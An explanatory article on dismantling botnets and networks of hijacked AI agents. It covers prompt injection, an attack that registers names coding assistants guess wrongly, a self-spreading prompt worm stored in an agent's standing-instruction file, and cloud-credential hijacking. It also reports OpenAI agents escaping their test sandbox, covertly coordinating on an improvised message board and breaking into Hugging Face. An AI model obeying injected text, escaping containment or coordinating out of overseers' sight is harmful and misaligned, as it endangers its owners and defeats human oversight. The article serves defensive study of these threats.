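# Coordinated takedown of networks of compromised AI agents

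## Botnets, compromised AI agents and what a takedown does

A takedown is a planned action to dismantle a network of hijacked computers or cut it off from whoever controls it. It usually takes several parties, because none of them can do it alone. Security firms work out how the malware gets its orders, domain registries and hosting companies switch off the addresses it uses, courts compel unwilling companies to help, and police arrest people. For almost two decades the usual target has been the botnet, in which one operator controls all the hijacked computers.

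AI agents are now a possible target too. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent is compromised when someone other than its owner has redirected it to serve their own purposes. Many agents that take orders from the same source, or pass instructions to one another, form an agent network. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) hijacked widely used coding assistants in experiments and argued that a criminal could build a botnet that way. A few months later, in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported on a malicious agent that recruits other agents to mine cryptocurrency.

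### The parts of a botnet

In *Marked for Disruption*, Ife, Shen and colleagues (2021) followed three criminal malware operations for a year. They define a botnet as a network of infected devices that a single actor controls through one or more command servers. Dridex, which stole bank logins, infected devices through email attachments and hacked websites, while Dorkbot spread on USB sticks and in chat messages. The program installed on each device, called a bot, stays there and takes instructions from the operator over a command channel. The operator uses the devices to send spam, steal data, extort money or flood websites with traffic, and may also rent the network to other criminals.

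Defenders target the command channel because all the bots depend on it. Removing a single bot hardly affects the operator (UC Santa Barbara lecture slides, 2013), while a command server at a fixed address is easy to block. Many operators have therefore moved to channels that are harder to cut off.

| Command channel | How the members get their orders | What it takes to cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed server | Each bot contacts an address written into its code. | Seizing the server or blocking the address |
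| Generated domains | A domain generation algorithm in each bot computes a fresh list of domain names every day, and the bot tries them until one responds correctly. | Registering or blocking every name on every list |
| Peer-to-peer | Members pass orders to one another and need no central server. | Feeding members false lists of peers until they lose touch with the real ones |
| Dead drop | Members read a page or record on an ordinary public service, where the operator leaves orders. | Getting the service to remove the page, and then its replacement |
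| Model API | Members send requests to a commercial language model, which relays orders or picks the next step. | Getting the company that runs the model to cancel the accounts or keys |

Generated domains can give the operator a large advantage over defenders. All the bots run the same code on the same input, often the date, so they produce the same list of names. The operator needs to register only one name on the list, while defenders have to hold every name, day after day. In 2009, an industry group set out to do this against the Conficker worm.

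Actual botnets mix these types. *So You Want to Take Over a Botnet* (Dittrich, 2012) describes Waledac, a spam botnet with command servers at the top, a middle tier of machines that exchanged lists of peers, and worker machines at the bottom. Another botnet, Storm, used a file-sharing network only to hide where its central servers were, though reporters and some researchers believed that commands travelled from peer to peer. Dittrich used the word "botnet" reluctantly because it reveals almost nothing about how a network is built and leads responders to look in the wrong places, problems that the term "agentic botnet" shares.

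The model API is the newest of the channels, and there is still little evidence for it. An API, or application programming interface, is the connection over which one program sends requests to another. Model providers sell access to their models this way and identify each customer by a secret string, the API key. *Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) cites RatGPT, a proof of concept that uses a public model only to relay an attacker's commands, hidden inside what look like normal requests.

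*The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program built to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It queries up to four commercial models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini) about what to do next, then carries out whichever action they return most often. Once released, it needs no attacker-run command server and no further human orders. Fetterman, who published the analysis for the security firm Cisco Talos, had no confirmation that anyone had used it against victims. The copy in public circulation contained dummy keys, so Talos never saw the whole loop run. The design still complicates a takedown, because such a program would keep running after its operator's arrest until somebody cancelled the keys.

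### The parts of an AI agent

An agent has more parts than a bot, and an attacker can get at it through nearly all of them. The Australian Signals Directorate describes these parts in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The central part is the model, which reads text and picks the next action. Software around the model supplies that text and carries out the action. Tools let the agent do things such as send email or run commands. Credentials such as passwords and API keys give it access to accounts, memory carries notes from one task to the next, and third-party add-ons extend what it can do.

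The simplest attack is prompt injection, which requires no break-in. Someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model follows them as though they came from its owner. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a ranking from a software-security foundation, links this and other weaknesses to real incidents. In the EchoLeak case, hidden prompts made AI assistants leak data. An attack on Gemini's memory showed that planted notes can change an agent's behaviour long after the first contact, and an exploit of a GitHub connector showed that attackers can poison components that agents load while running. A cruder method is to steal an agent's credentials and pose as the agent. If the surrounding software checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can also keep using an approval that should have lapsed.

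How much the attacker gains depends on what the owner has allowed the agent to do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the hypothetical example of an agent that approves purchases. An attacker takes over one minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains all the agent's privileges, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action ran under a trusted identity. Any agent that relies on the purchasing agent is also exposed.

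Attackers can use a hijacked agent in two ways, and the clean-up depends on which one they use. In the scenario of Spira and colleagues, they use the agent to get into its owner's computer. The agent downloads a poisoned software project, follows the instructions inside and installs an ordinary bot. The result is a conventional botnet, so the old methods should work on it. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack in which the agent itself becomes part of the botnet. The attacker instructs it to fetch text from a web address the attacker controls and do what the text says. The attacker can then change the orders without infecting the agent again, and antivirus software may have no malicious program to find.

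### Hijacked agents, attackers' agents and disobedient agents

News reports use "rogue agents" and "AI botnet" for at least three things that call for different responses.

The most important case here is an attacker hijacking someone else's agents. The owner is a victim, like the owner of an infected PC, and will want the agent back in working order.

In other cases the agents belong to the attacker from the start. *BOSSAI*, published in November 2026 by the research unit of the security firm Acronis, documents one operator who used 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries, with Taiwan's emergency services among the targets. *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet* (Fadilpašić, 2026), published earlier that year, describes a man who told Google's command-line agent that he was an authorised security tester. The agent then helped him build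 a botnet, though the botnet itself was not made up of agents.

Other agents act against their own developers' wishes without an outsider directing them. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) mentions OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a pre-release test of their hacking skills, with their safety classifiers off. The German wiki incident, which also involved OpenAI agents, is another example.

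Specialists also use the terms inconsistently. The Australian Signals Directorate includes compromised agents that mislead neighbouring agents under "rogue agents", whereas Sotiropoulos and colleagues use the term for misalignment, concealment and self-directed action.

Who owns an agent determines whom a response will hurt. A model provider can cancel an attacker's own account without harming bystanders, and a developer can switch off its own agents without asking anyone. Cancelling the account behind a hijacked agent punishes the victim, so these are the cases that call for coordination between owners, providers and police. The other incidents are still evidence of which channels agents can use and how companies react. The Cisco Talos podcast episode *What sandbox-breaking AI swarms reveal about tomorrow's cyber threats* draws on incidents in which groups of agents appeared to coordinate,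 work around constraints and use public internet services.

Ownership also limits one reassuring argument about swarms of AI agents. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet". Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that such a swarm would face constraints that no botnet ever had. Agents need models and computing power. Commercial providers can monitor them and cut them off, and attackers who switch to open models still have to pay for computing.

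This is true of agents that attackers run at their own expense. But a hijacked agent runs on its owner's account, and the owner pays. The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) is even less constrained, because it runs open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on the machines it infects. Each new infection costs the attacker nothing extra, and no provider can refuse service.

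### Four aims of a takedown

"Takedown" covers four aims that are easily confused. Defenders may want to cut off the operator's commands so that the network's members sit idle, take over the command channel so that the members report to them, clean the members, or catch the operator. Several well-known operations achieved one of these aims and failed at the rest.

The spam botnet Pushdo was cut off from its commands for about two days in August 2010. A security start-up approached the hosting companies that controlled two-thirds of its command servers, and spam volumes fell. Dittrich recounts that the backup servers then took over and the botnet returned to full strength. Defenders got further with Torpig, a botnet that stole passwords. Researchers in Santa Barbara worked out which domains the bots would try next, registered them first and controlled the command channel for roughly ten days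 in January 2009. The criminals noticed, updated the bots and regained control of the network.

Cleaning infected machines has proved harder than either. Bambenek, in *Takedowns Case studies and what we all could be doing better*, noted that defenders had disabled criminal control of Conficker while some 600,000 machines remained infected. The Dutch police came closer to the full set of aims with Bredolab, a network that installed other criminals' malware. In October 2010 they shut down 143 command servers, helped to arrest a suspect and used the captured command channel to show victims a warning with a link to cleaning instructions. At most about 100,000 people followed the link. The police had estimated 30 million infections, and no counting method was published, but even if the estimate was ten times too high, the great majority of victims did not follow the link.

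Catching a botnet's operator can come down to luck. In the Mariposa case, police could make an arrest only because one of the leaders once connected without the service that hid his IP address. The criminals also retaliated against the effort to stop them by flooding the security firm Defence Intelligence with junk traffic, which knocked it offline. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* reports that a local university and a few government agencies in Ottawa also lost their connections.

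Operators who stay free can rebuild, and Ife and colleagues point out that they may build something tougher. This makes success hard to define. Dittrich counted the September 2011 action against the Kelihos botnet as a success at the first attempt, but another attempt followed in 2012, and the criminals had rebuilt their network by the next day. Bambenek later counted about four attempts, and the effects of each lasted days at most.

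The aims can also conflict. Defenders need a working channel to reach infected machines remotely, so if they cut the channel first, they may lose the chance to warn owners or clean the machines. The conflict could be sharper with agents. A provider that suspends a hijacked agent's account stops the harm at once, but the planted instructions may still be in the agent's memory when the owner gets the account back.

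### Services that other people need

Botnet takedowns usually had the advantage of targeting infrastructure that served only the criminals. Nobody else needed Bredolab's command servers, or the 277 domains that a court ordered out of service in the case against Waledac. An operation against No-IP, which gives its customers' computers lasting names on the internet, shows the risk of targeting infrastructure that others also use. Bambenek judged that the people behind it cooperated with no outside body, made no apparent estimate of the collateral damage and tried to take over a third party's systems without being able to manage them.

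An agent network could operate with very little infrastructure of its own. Spira and colleagues list GitHub, Docker Hub, Hugging Face, Google Maps, Amazon and eBay among the places from which agents fetch material that anyone can publish. A program like CLOSEDQUORUM would send its requests to the same companies that serve paying customers. Defenders cannot seize GitHub or block Gemini as they would a criminal's rented server, because millions of other people use these services lawfully. They have to find the particular repository, page or key the attacker uses and persuade the company to remove it.

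## How AI agents are hijacked and joined into networks

An attacker can hijack a single agent by sending its owner an email with hidden instructions. Building a network this way is slow, because each victim needs a separate message. Putting the instructions on an obscure web page takes less work, but few agents will visit it, and breaking into a popular site is hard. In July 2026, Spira and colleagues described a way around this. Agents often get the names of popular resources wrong, so an attacker can register the wrong names in advance and wait for agents to use them.

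### Agents that fetch the wrong files

The attack depends on users asking for software without naming its owner. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a project's address is the owner's account name followed by the project's name. Users usually remember only the project's name, so they might tell a coding assistant to download "librepods". If the assistant doesn't look up the owner, the model guesses the account name, and the download comes from whoever holds that account.

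The researchers first asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the command to download each of 15 projects, repeating every question 100 times. The models named the wrong owner 92.4% of the time for ten projects created in 2025 and trending on GitHub, but only 0.9% of the time for five famous projects from 2013 to 2018. The researchers think this is because the old projects were in the models' training data and the new ones were not. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the recent projects and was still wrong 72.3% of the time. Developers have since released newer models, but trending projects will often be newer than a model's training data.

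Many of these wrong answers are useless to an attacker, because they name a real but unrelated account or a placeholder such as "username". In 27% of the answers about recent projects, the models gave a name that an attacker could register. Models often repeat the project's name as the owner's name. For two of the ten projects, all six models produced the same unregistered address, so a single registration can catch agents that run on competing companies' models.

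In tests, the command-line version of the coding assistant Cursor gave the right address 93.4% of the time when it first searched the web for the name, and 0.9% of the time when it did not. It skipped the search in about a third of the runs that produced an address. Whether it searched depended on the model and on how the user worded the request.

The team then tried the whole attack on six coding assistants, using librepods as the bait. They registered the account name that the models most often made up. The test files included a script that looked like a routine set-up check but collected fake API keys planted for the experiment and sent them to the researchers.

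They ran a similar attack on OpenClaw and two related assistants. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers and talk to through messaging apps. The assistants install add-ons, known as skills, from a marketplace called ClawHub. In 38 of 40 trials across four models, when a user asked OpenClaw for "skill vetter", the second most downloaded skill, it dropped the first word and looked for "vetter", a name nobody had registered. In a wider test of 14 skills on one model, 127 of 140 requests led to an unregistered name.

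| Tool and model | Trials | Fetched the attacker's files | Overall rate of running the attacker's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5) | 20 | 10 | 20% |
| Cursor (Sonnet 4.5) | 20 | 7 | 25% |
| Cursor CLI (Grok Code) | 20 | 17 | 30% |
| Copilot Chat (GPT-4.1) | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Cline (KAT-Coder-Pro V1) | 20 | 11 | 45% |
| Windsurf (SWE-1.5) | 20 | 20 | 65% |
| OpenClaw (GPT-5.4 Codex) | 10 | 10 | 40% |
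| OpenClaw (Opus 4.6) | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw (Sonnet 4.6) | 10 each | 10 each | 100% each |

These samples are small. Four successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 44%, so the ranking of the coding tools is unreliable. The experiments do show that the attack works on all of them at least some of the time. Some tools read the planted files only after the user asked a harmless follow-up question, such as how to run the project.

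Spira and colleagues showed code execution but did not build a botnet. In the assistants' case, the code gave an outside address control of the computer's terminal, which is usually the first step in turning a machine into a bot. But all the victims were the researchers' own machines, and the researchers did not try to collect many of them or control them for long. They published only harmless copies of the skill on the public marketplace and added the attack on their own computers, so the experiment did not test whether ClawHub's malware scanning would have stopped the harmful version.

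The companies' replies suggest that coordinating them against such an attack could be difficult. GitHub answered that the risk came from how agents behave and that letting people register unclaimed names was expected behaviour. Cursor's bug bounty excluded prompt injection, Anthropic pointed out that the affected applications were other companies' products, and OpenClaw's maintainers treated an installed skill as something the user had chosen to trust. ClawHub was more receptive. It accepted that made-up names were a supply-chain risk and was considering reserving the riskiest ones, a form of defensive registration, which botnet fighters have long used.

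### Instructions that pass from agent to agent

In the attack on made-up names, every victim gets its instructions from one repository or skill, so removing it stops new infections. By contrast, *AgentWorm* describes a worm (a program that copies itself from one victim to the next) made almost entirely of ordinary sentences.

The researchers tested the worm on OpenClaw, which had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. Each OpenClaw agent keeps a text file of standing instructions and loads it at every start. The attack gets an agent to copy the worm's text into this file. The agent then carries out the attacker's task whenever it starts, and passes the text to other agents in shared chats. The agent cannot reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from a stranger's, because the model receives both as text.

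The team tested three ways of spreading the infection: a link to a web page, a malicious skill, and a plain message asking the other agent to adopt the text. They combined each with three tasks and five models and ran every combination 50 times, for 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the text stayed in the victim's file, the task ran after a restart, and the victim then passed the text on.

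By that standard, 63% of the trials succeeded. The rate ranged from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. Malicious skills worked best, at 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web links. The task closest to a botnet, in which the agent fetches new orders from a web address, succeeded in 57% of trials. Allowing the attacker up to three attempts instead of one raised the success rate with DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%.

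In a further 90 trials, the worm's text was always still in the file after five restarts. The researchers also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five steps from the first victim. Chains that used skills averaged 4.8 steps and those that used web links 4.1. Chains of direct messages averaged only 3.0, because each agent reworded the text slightly, making the instructions vaguer. The worm also worked on a second platform, Hermes Agent, in 57% of 60 trials. Hermes scans new skills and blocked the original versions every time, so the team had to rewrite them.

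The experiments all ran on one physical computer, with simulated chat channels and no human participants. From the results, the researchers projected how the worm would spread among 40,000 agents that each meet five others per round. They projected that 95% or more would end up infected if owners cleaned 5% of infected agents per round, and 37% to 58% if owners cleaned 50%. This projection is the weakest part of the paper because it assumes that any agent is equally likely to meet any other and that all of them are as vulnerable as the ones in the laboratory. The researchers expect slower spread in practice, since real chats carry other traffic and people may notice an odd request to change an agent's settings.

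The tests of defences matter more for a takedown. Blocking shell commands stopped the attacker's tasks from running, but infected agents kept spreading the worm at nearly the same rate. An operator could therefore lose all visible activity and still keep most of the infected agents. Running the agent's tools in a sandbox, a sealed-off container that discards changes when the session ends, cut the attack's success rate to zero. OpenClaw already offers this setting, but the researchers found it switched on in none of the 50 real configurations they collected from GitHub, though people who post their settings publicly may not be typical users.

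Agents can also be joined together without a worm, since those that belong to one company may already be connected through shared permissions. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (October 2026) summarizes reporting by The Decoder on an attack by Zenity Labs on Amazon's platform for business agents. The researchers injected a prompt into one publicly reachable agent and obtained its temporary cloud credentials. The platform's default settings gave those credentials access to every other agent in the same account and region, including the power to change the agents' memories. An attacker could have taken over all of a company's agents at once, without injecting prompts into the others.

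*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives an example, with invented numbers, in which an infection spreads across two classes of agent even though it would die out in either class alone. Within each class, an infected agent infects fewer than one other on average. But the classes also infect each other, which raises the overall growth factor to 1.092, just enough for the infection to keep spreading. Isolating agents from outside contact and stopping infections from persisting lowers it to 0.381. If real networks behave like this, a platform could judge its own agents safe and still help to sustain an outbreak elsewhere.

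### Hijacked agents outside the laboratory

Researchers are now demonstrating attacks on agents in quick succession. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists four research teams that hijacked agents in four different ways within ten days in July. Their targets included Anthropic's browser agent and an agent's memory. There is less evidence that criminals do the same, and the published figures are mostly counts of traps rather than victims.

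The largest of these numbers is the 824 malicious skills that the security firm Koi identified on ClawHub. Spira and colleagues cite this count as evidence that attackers get past the marketplace's checks. ClawHub listed more than 56,000 skills at the time of their study. A malicious skill does harm only if someone installs it, so 824 skills could correspond to a handful of hijacked agents or many thousands.

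Reports of poisoned web pages have the same problem. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to push visiting agents into making cryptocurrency payments. This shows that someone is trying to exploit agents for money, but one would have to count the agents that paid to know whether the attempts work.

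TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, from August 2026, comes closer to showing real victims, as it reports that agents installed such code inside corporate networks. Some websites publish a file called llms.txt, which points AI tools to useful documentation. Researchers found that these files on 120 domains referred to names nobody had claimed, so anyone could register them and control what agents found there. This is nearly the same weakness as in the study of made-up names, but here the website supplies the wrong name and the model only follows it, so better models would not remove the risk.

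The closest thing to an agent botnet in criminal use is the cryptocurrency-mining operation that Fadilpašić reported in late October. Besides recruiting other agents, the malicious agent searched the internet for language models that their owners had left exposed and tried to hijack them. An exposed model is less valuable to an attacker than a personal assistant with its owner's passwords, because it provides computing power but not necessarily access to anyone's accounts. But the operation used an agent to do the recruiting, where botnet operators used to use a simple scanning program.

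Matsuoka studied a scenario in which an attacker plants dormant instructions in many agents and later activates them with one message. He sorted the evidence by whether it came from a controlled experiment, a real but unharmed system, or a confirmed attack, and did not treat proof of separate steps as proof that anyone had combined them. In the evidence he reviewed up to 5 August 2026, he found incidents that matched individual steps but no public case of the whole sequence.

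The operator of BOSSAI owned all 12 agents, so the case does not count as a hijacking. Acronis found that the operator, who worked alone from Taiwan, had aimed the agents at hundreds of organisations. Acronis also confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services providers, with theft of medical and personal data.

The case also shows what slows attackers down. Commercial models helped the operator build infrastructure but repeatedly refused to look for vulnerabilities or exploit them, and several asked for proof that the work was legal. The operator fell back on models that ran on local hardware and had been modified not to refuse. These were less capable, produced more output than one person could check and made frequent mistakes. The agents had been told not to bother the operator, and they skipped a Honduran military base because they judged it outside their assignment.

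### The dispute over a botnet across the internet

OpenAI agents escaped their test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into Hugging Face. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, had improvised a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some risked their own test scores to run experiments whose results might help the group.

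Dario Amodei based his September warning of an internet-wide botnet on this incident. His claim was more limited than many headlines suggested. He wrote of his "worry" that such a swarm "could be capable" of creating one within six to twelve months, and put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He was describing what a swarm might be able to do by some point between March and September 2027, so the absence of such a botnet in December 2026 is not evidence for or against his claim. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him the same day that companies needed to slow the pace of development, but this does not necessarily mean Altman accepted the botnet forecast.

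Security specialists objected to Amodei's warning. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in his newsletter that it "is not a credible warning". Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, summarises Martin's argument that Amodei did not explain how the swarm would exploit so many systems, or how the botnet would persist or evade the police. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify told Sabin that the internet has too many different networks and technologies for a single takeover to be easy to imagine, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, places the warning in a familiar pattern, in which experts have predicted digital catastrophe for thirty years and treated each other's fear as evidence.

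Lawson's point is a good reason to demand more than a worried executive's word, but it cannot settle the matter, because a long run of false alarms about human hackers reveals little about what a group of 700 agents can do. Martin's questions are harder to answer. The strongest evidence for persistence comes from the AgentWorm tests, in which 90 out of 90 infections survived five restarts, but the agents' sandbox was switched off and nobody was trying to remove the infections. The botnet Amodei has in mind would also have to persist on ordinary computers, phones and servers, and no experiment described so far comes close to testing that.

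A former Anthropic employee said that a deployed model could copy itself to thousands of computers. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replied that the most capable models need machines that are "functionally supercomputers", so there is no chance of their copying themselves out of the data centre and running elsewhere. His argument is strong against that claim, but it applies less to hijacked agents, which are already connected to a model when the attacker takes them over, and to worms that carry a smaller model. A swarm could also stay where it is and command simple bots elsewhere, as human operators always have.

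The evidence supports Amodei least on scale. If an attacker captured every one of the roughly 40,000 active OpenClaw agents, the network would be about a fifteenth the size of what remained of Conficker after defenders cut it off from its operators. An agent with access to email, files and payments may be worth far more to a criminal than an infected PC, but 40,000 of them are still far less than the whole internet. BOSSAI also suggests that one person already struggles to run a dozen agents when the best models refuse to help. Refusals did not hold back the Hugging Face agents, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards. Critics are right that this makes the incident a poor guide to what criminals can do today, though it is more useful for judging what they could do with an equally capable model that has no safeguards.

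Some practitioners take a middle position that fits the evidence better. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause billions of dollars in damage, because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Jack Nelson of Ivanti said that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could be very disruptive. Neither scenario requires anyone to control the whole internet. The experiments with made-up names and malicious skills show one way such a network might start, with a single poisoned resource that many agents trust. It could be small by the standards of past botnets and still be worth a coordinated takedown.

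## How an industry group blocked Conficker's domains

In early 2009, Microsoft, antivirus companies, academic researchers and the operators of about 110 top-level domains worked together to stop the author of the Conficker worm from sending commands to millions of infected computers. They became known as the Conficker Working Group. No government led the group and it had no budget, but it became a model for later groups fighting other malware.

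Two reviews describe the effort in detail. Piscitello wrote *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010) while working at ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names. The US Department of Homeland Security commissioned the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), which draws on interviews with 15 members of the working group. Those members also commented on the draft, so its admissions of failure are more credible than its claims of success.

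### How the worm looked for orders

Conficker appeared on 21 November 2008. It spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier, but the security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January. At first the infected computers did little except spread the worm and wait for instructions.

Each computer generated a list of 250 domain names every day and tried to contact all of them to get instructions. In the first version, the names ended in .com, .net, .org, .info or .biz. A second version, released on 29 December, had its own list of 250 names and added three country endings, including China's .cn. Conficker's author, whom nobody had publicly identified by the time of the reviews, needed only one of these names to reach every machine running that version. The computers ran only code that carried the author's cryptographic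 signature, so defenders who registered a name could block orders sent through it but could not issue their own.

To register the names first, defenders had to work out the lists themselves. Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere took the worm's code apart and copied the algorithm. A team at SRI International, a non-profit research institute, found it easier to infect test computers, move the clocks forward and record which names the worm looked for (Krebs, 2009, *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm*).

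### From one firm to a working group

A few weeks earlier, defenders had failed to keep another botnet offline even though they knew which domain names it would use. After hosting companies cut off the command servers of Srizbi, a botnet that sent billions of spam emails a day, its bots fell back on four generated domain names that changed every 72 hours. The security company FireEye registered these names until the costs became too high. A day after it stopped, somebody else registered the next ones and the spam resumed.

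Conficker involved far more domain names, and at first nobody coordinated their registration. SRI found that researchers and antivirus companies had separately registered hundreds of them, mostly to estimate the size of the botnet. One researcher told Krebs that he had registered some under the names of the FBI and Microsoft. Meanwhile, the FBI was trying to find out who held such domains.

Support Intelligence, a small security firm in San Francisco, did the largest share of the work. It registered 500 names a day at its own expense through a registrar, a company that sells domain names to the public. CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and the Industry Response* (2009), a reprint of Microsoft's account, puts the cost of registering that many names at thousands of dollars a day. On 28 January 2009 the firm asked ICANN for financial relief. Other companies had started to contribute, but Neustar,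 which ran .biz, concluded that the arrangement could not last.

The registries, which run the top-level domains, could block names much more cheaply than anyone could buy them. But Krebs reported that the contracts for .com, .net and .org prohibited their registries from reserving names on their own initiative, and ICANN also charged a fee for each registration. Rodney Joffe of Neustar asked ICANN to waive the fees because the worm threatened the security of the domain name system. ICANN had never received such a request before, but it agreed.

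ICANN's management and lawyers met the FBI, Microsoft, security researchers and three registry companies in Atlanta on 3 February 2009, during a conference on domain name security. The three companies, Verisign, Afilias and Neustar, managed all five top-level domains that Conficker's first version used, so those at the meeting could agree to block its entire list. ICANN took on contacting the country registries and handling the contract waivers until 1 April.

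The daily routine that came out of the meeting had five steps:

1. Researchers ran the algorithm forward and produced lists of future names.
2. They looked for names that already belonged to someone and checked whether the owner was legitimate.
3. They sent each registry the names in its own domain.
4. The registry either withheld the names from sale or registered them and pointed them at a sinkhole, a defenders' server that received the bots' traffic.
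5. Shortly before the bots were due to use the names, members checked that none had slipped through.

The second step could not be automated because some randomly generated names matched real websites. One belonged to Southwest Airlines, and millions of infected computers were due to contact it on 13 March. The airline pointed the domain to one of the industry group's sinkholes beforehand. Registries also shut down some legitimate sites by mistake, though the Rendon Group found few complaints and reported that the owners soon got their sites back. It also acknowledged that people might question the industry group's authority to take down domains without a regulator's oversight.

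Kaspersky Lab and OpenDNS added a second defense. OpenDNS looks up domain names for its users, so it could redirect a year's worth of Conficker names to the sinkholes. This protected those users even when Conficker's author had registered a name first.

The group had worried about getting China's cooperation, but the Chinese authorities readily agreed soon after a public holiday and blocked the .cn names. According to some analysts, they also took over names that already had owners without investigating them first. On 12 February, Microsoft announced the partnership and offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of Conficker's author. By then, the group had registered every name Conficker would generate over the next ten days.

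### From 250 names to 50,000

Conficker's author responded within weeks with new versions. Sources use different names for these versions, so "Conficker C" can mean two different programs. The labels below are SRI's, which most members of the group used.

| SRI's label | Microsoft's label | First seen | How it looked for orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 21 November 2008 | 250 names a day in 5 top-level domains |
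| B | B | 29 December 2008 | 250 names a day in 8 top-level domains |
| B++ | C | Mid-February 2009 | As B, with a new way to update that needed no domain |
| C | D | Between 20 February and 4 March 2009, depending on the source | From 1 April, 50,000 names a day in about 110 top-level domains, plus a peer-to-peer channel |
| E | E | 7 or 8 April 2009 | Peer-to-peer |

The Rendon Group calculated that the members had less than three weeks to organise blocking Conficker C's domain names across more than 100 countries. Most of the new top-level domains were country codes, such as .in for India. SecurityWeek noted that the registries that run these generally have no formal relationship with ICANN, so ICANN could only ask them to help.

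ICANN had never tried to coordinate an emergency response with all the country registries. Some of its contact details were out of date, and others led to people who had no authority to act. Its staff sent each registry a briefing on Conficker and a list of the names to block. One registry took the message as a threat. Several said they had to consider national law first, and some refused to block names without a court order. Piscitello pointed out that waiting even one day for a court order can hold up the response when the list changes daily.

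It is unclear how complete the blocking was. Microsoft credited ICANN with securing the cooperation of all 110 domains. The Rendon Group found that the "vast majority" of the country registries cooperated and that a few considered the request illegal under their own rules. The Rendon Group's finding is more credible because Piscitello also recorded refusals, and ICANN had good reason to report full cooperation if it had achieved it.

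The expansion strained the group. It had begun as an email list of nine people who nearly all knew one another, and members admitted newcomers when someone they trusted could vouch for them. By late March the list had at least 300 people, which was too many for making decisions, and some members feared that the worm's author was on the list. In mid-March the group split into subgroups for malware analysis, domain registration, sinkhole data, clean-up and public relations, with a core of about a dozen people making the main decisions. Nearly all the interviewees approved of the split, and many wished the group had done it sooner.

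Vetting through personal trust also kept out people who could have helped. When SRI published its analysis of the first two versions on 4 February, none of its researchers belonged to the group. Another researcher, who joined more than a month after the group formed, said "nobody invited us".

### How much damage one missed name could do

With versions A and B, each infected computer tried every name on its list, so a single missed name could reach all of them. Symantec's *W32.Downadup.C Pseudo-Random Domain Name Generation* (2009) explains that with version C, each computer picked 500 of the 50,000 names at random and tried them once a day. Any one name therefore reached only about 1% of the computers on a given day.

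A computer has a 0.99 chance of avoiding one particular name. If the author controls *n* names, the chance that it avoids all of them is about 0.99ⁿ, so the share of computers reached is about 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The same formula applies if the author controls one name a day for *n* days.

| Names the author manages to register | Share of computers reached |
|---|---|
| 1 name on one day | 1% |
| 1 name a day for 30 days | 26% |
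| 10 names on one day | 9.6% |
| 50 names on one day (99.9% of the list blocked) | About 40% |
| 455 names on one day (one of 110 top-level domains left open) | 99% |

These figures assume that every computer is online every day and that the names are spread evenly over the top-level domains. Symantec's estimate for one name a day was higher, at about a third of the botnet within a month. This is close to the result of adding 1% for each day, which counts some computers twice.

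The calculation shows that version C made defenders' occasional mistakes less harmful but a refusal by a whole registry much more harmful. An author who could register 69 names a day in one uncooperative country domain would reach half of the botnet. Reaching even a few computers might have been enough, because they could pass new code to others over the peer-to-peer channel. Some members therefore suspected that the 50,000 names were a decoy to exhaust them.

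### What the blocking achieved

The group made its most serious mistakes in March, when it was still blocking the shorter lists. It missed two or three domain names. The Rendon Group gives both figures and attributes the mistakes mainly to human error. Nearly a million computers updated to version C. On 19 March, one member wrote to the others that they had lost the battle, although most of the botnet was still running the older versions.

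Nothing happened on 1 April, despite weeks of alarming news coverage. A week later the author used the peer-to-peer channel to send version E to computers that already had version C. Version E installed the spam program Waledac and fake antivirus software, then removed itself on 3 May. The author apparently rented out this part of the botnet to other criminals.

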